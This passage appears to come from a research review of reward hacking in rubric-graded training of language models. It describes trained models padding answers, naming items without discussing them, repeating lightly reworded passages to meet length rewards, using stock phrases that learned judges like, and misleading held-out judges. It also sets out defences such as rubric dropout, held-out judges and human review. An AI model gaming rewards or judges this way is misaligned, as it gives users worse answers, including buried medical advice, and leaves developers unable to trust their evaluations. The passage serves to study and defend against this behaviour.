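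Training on the ordinary weighted sum raised the usual score, which is the one developers normally publish, by 5.5 points, while the consensus score fell by more than half. The trained model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which is that the model should not bury the referral in a long text.

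Length wasn't the main cause, since much shorter answers did almost as badly. The team blames the practice of adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missing decision with easy points. To test this, they edited 300 of the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1.

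All-or-nothing groups make this harder. Suppose eight equally weighted criteria form two groups of four, and an answer meets the three easy ones in each group. It gets 75% under a weighted sum but zero under grouping. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss without changing the criteria, so adding them up was clearly part of the problem. The missing criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues describe could explain much of the remaining loss. The untrained model's 54.1 isn't an ideal target, though, because it came partly from cautious answers that left out most of what the usual criteria require.

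The same kind of reward raised scores on held-out criteria by 16.0 points in writing, but lowered them by 28.9 in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. Two judges without rubrics also preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The study does not establish why writing differed. The result fits the gains of LongWriter-Zero and Writer-R1, but human readers would need to confirm it because judges do poorly on creative writing.

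### Meeting a rule without serving its purpose

Exact checks establish with certainty whether an output meets a rule, but a model can still meet the rule in a useless way. *LongWriter-Zero* gives full marks for length to any text within the target range, which for a 3,000-word essay is 2,700 to 3,300 words. A shorter text gets a proportional share, so 1,350 words earn half marks. A model can double that length reward by repeating the same 1,350 words.

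During training, the model sometimes reached the required length by inserting slightly altered copies of earlier passages. The team already penalized repeated sentences and phrases, but the penalty missed copies with small changes of wording. The word counts were correct throughout, but a higher count no longer meant that the text had more content.

The model also exploited the learned reward by starting stories with stock openings such as "Early morning..." and adding unnecessary sophisticated words, because both tended to score well.

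A published rule has one advantage over a judge because people can check it before training starts for loopholes such as the word lists in the ExecRubrics program for grading arguments. Finding a judge's weaknesses takes experiments, like the edits to medical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Those edits needed no training, so developers could run similar tests on any reward before using it.

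### Comparing the defences

Combining rewards works when the developer knows what the first reward doesn't measure, as Chen and colleagues did when they added relevance to precision. But the result depends on how the rewards are weighted, as the problem with detail shows, and a new reward can have its own loopholes, as the repetition penalty in *LongWriter-Zero* did.

Another defence is to keep changing the rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick pays off every time. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on separate benchmarks. These are Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model:

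| Subject | Best score without dropout | Late average without dropout | Late average with 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline with almost no downside. Stopping training near the peak would have worked better, because even with dropout the late science average was about ten points below the earlier peak. Picking the highest of many noisy scores always overstates the peak somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The training judge's scores didn't indicate when to stop, because they kept rising. In medicine, they reached 72% while Claude's scores were falling.

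Knowing when to stop training therefore requires a held-out judge, one that supplies no rewards. Claude cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every response. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This likelihood closely followed the panel's scores and stopped rising midway through training with the weak judge. However, it can't reveal faults in the rubric, because it measures only how far the model has absorbed it.

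Held-out judges can also disagree sharply. In the science test of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model in about 1% of pairs and another preferred it in 90%. A team using only one of them would have been confident in its result, whichever judge it chose. Trained models can also learn to mislead judges that were not used in their training, as Liu, Yu and colleagues found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026).

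The remaining option is to have people read the outputs. Experts are too expensive to grade every response, but exploitation is easier to find than most faults because training makes it common. If a trick appears in 10% of a model's outputs, someone who reads 30 of them has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. Some tricks would be obvious sooner. Late in the science training without dropout, for example, every response ran until it hit the length limit.

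Spotting subtler damage, such as a wrong dose or a missing referral, takes a reader who knows the subject. Those readers should give their own opinion of the text before they see the rubric, because a reader who only applies the rubric will miss whatever it leaves out.
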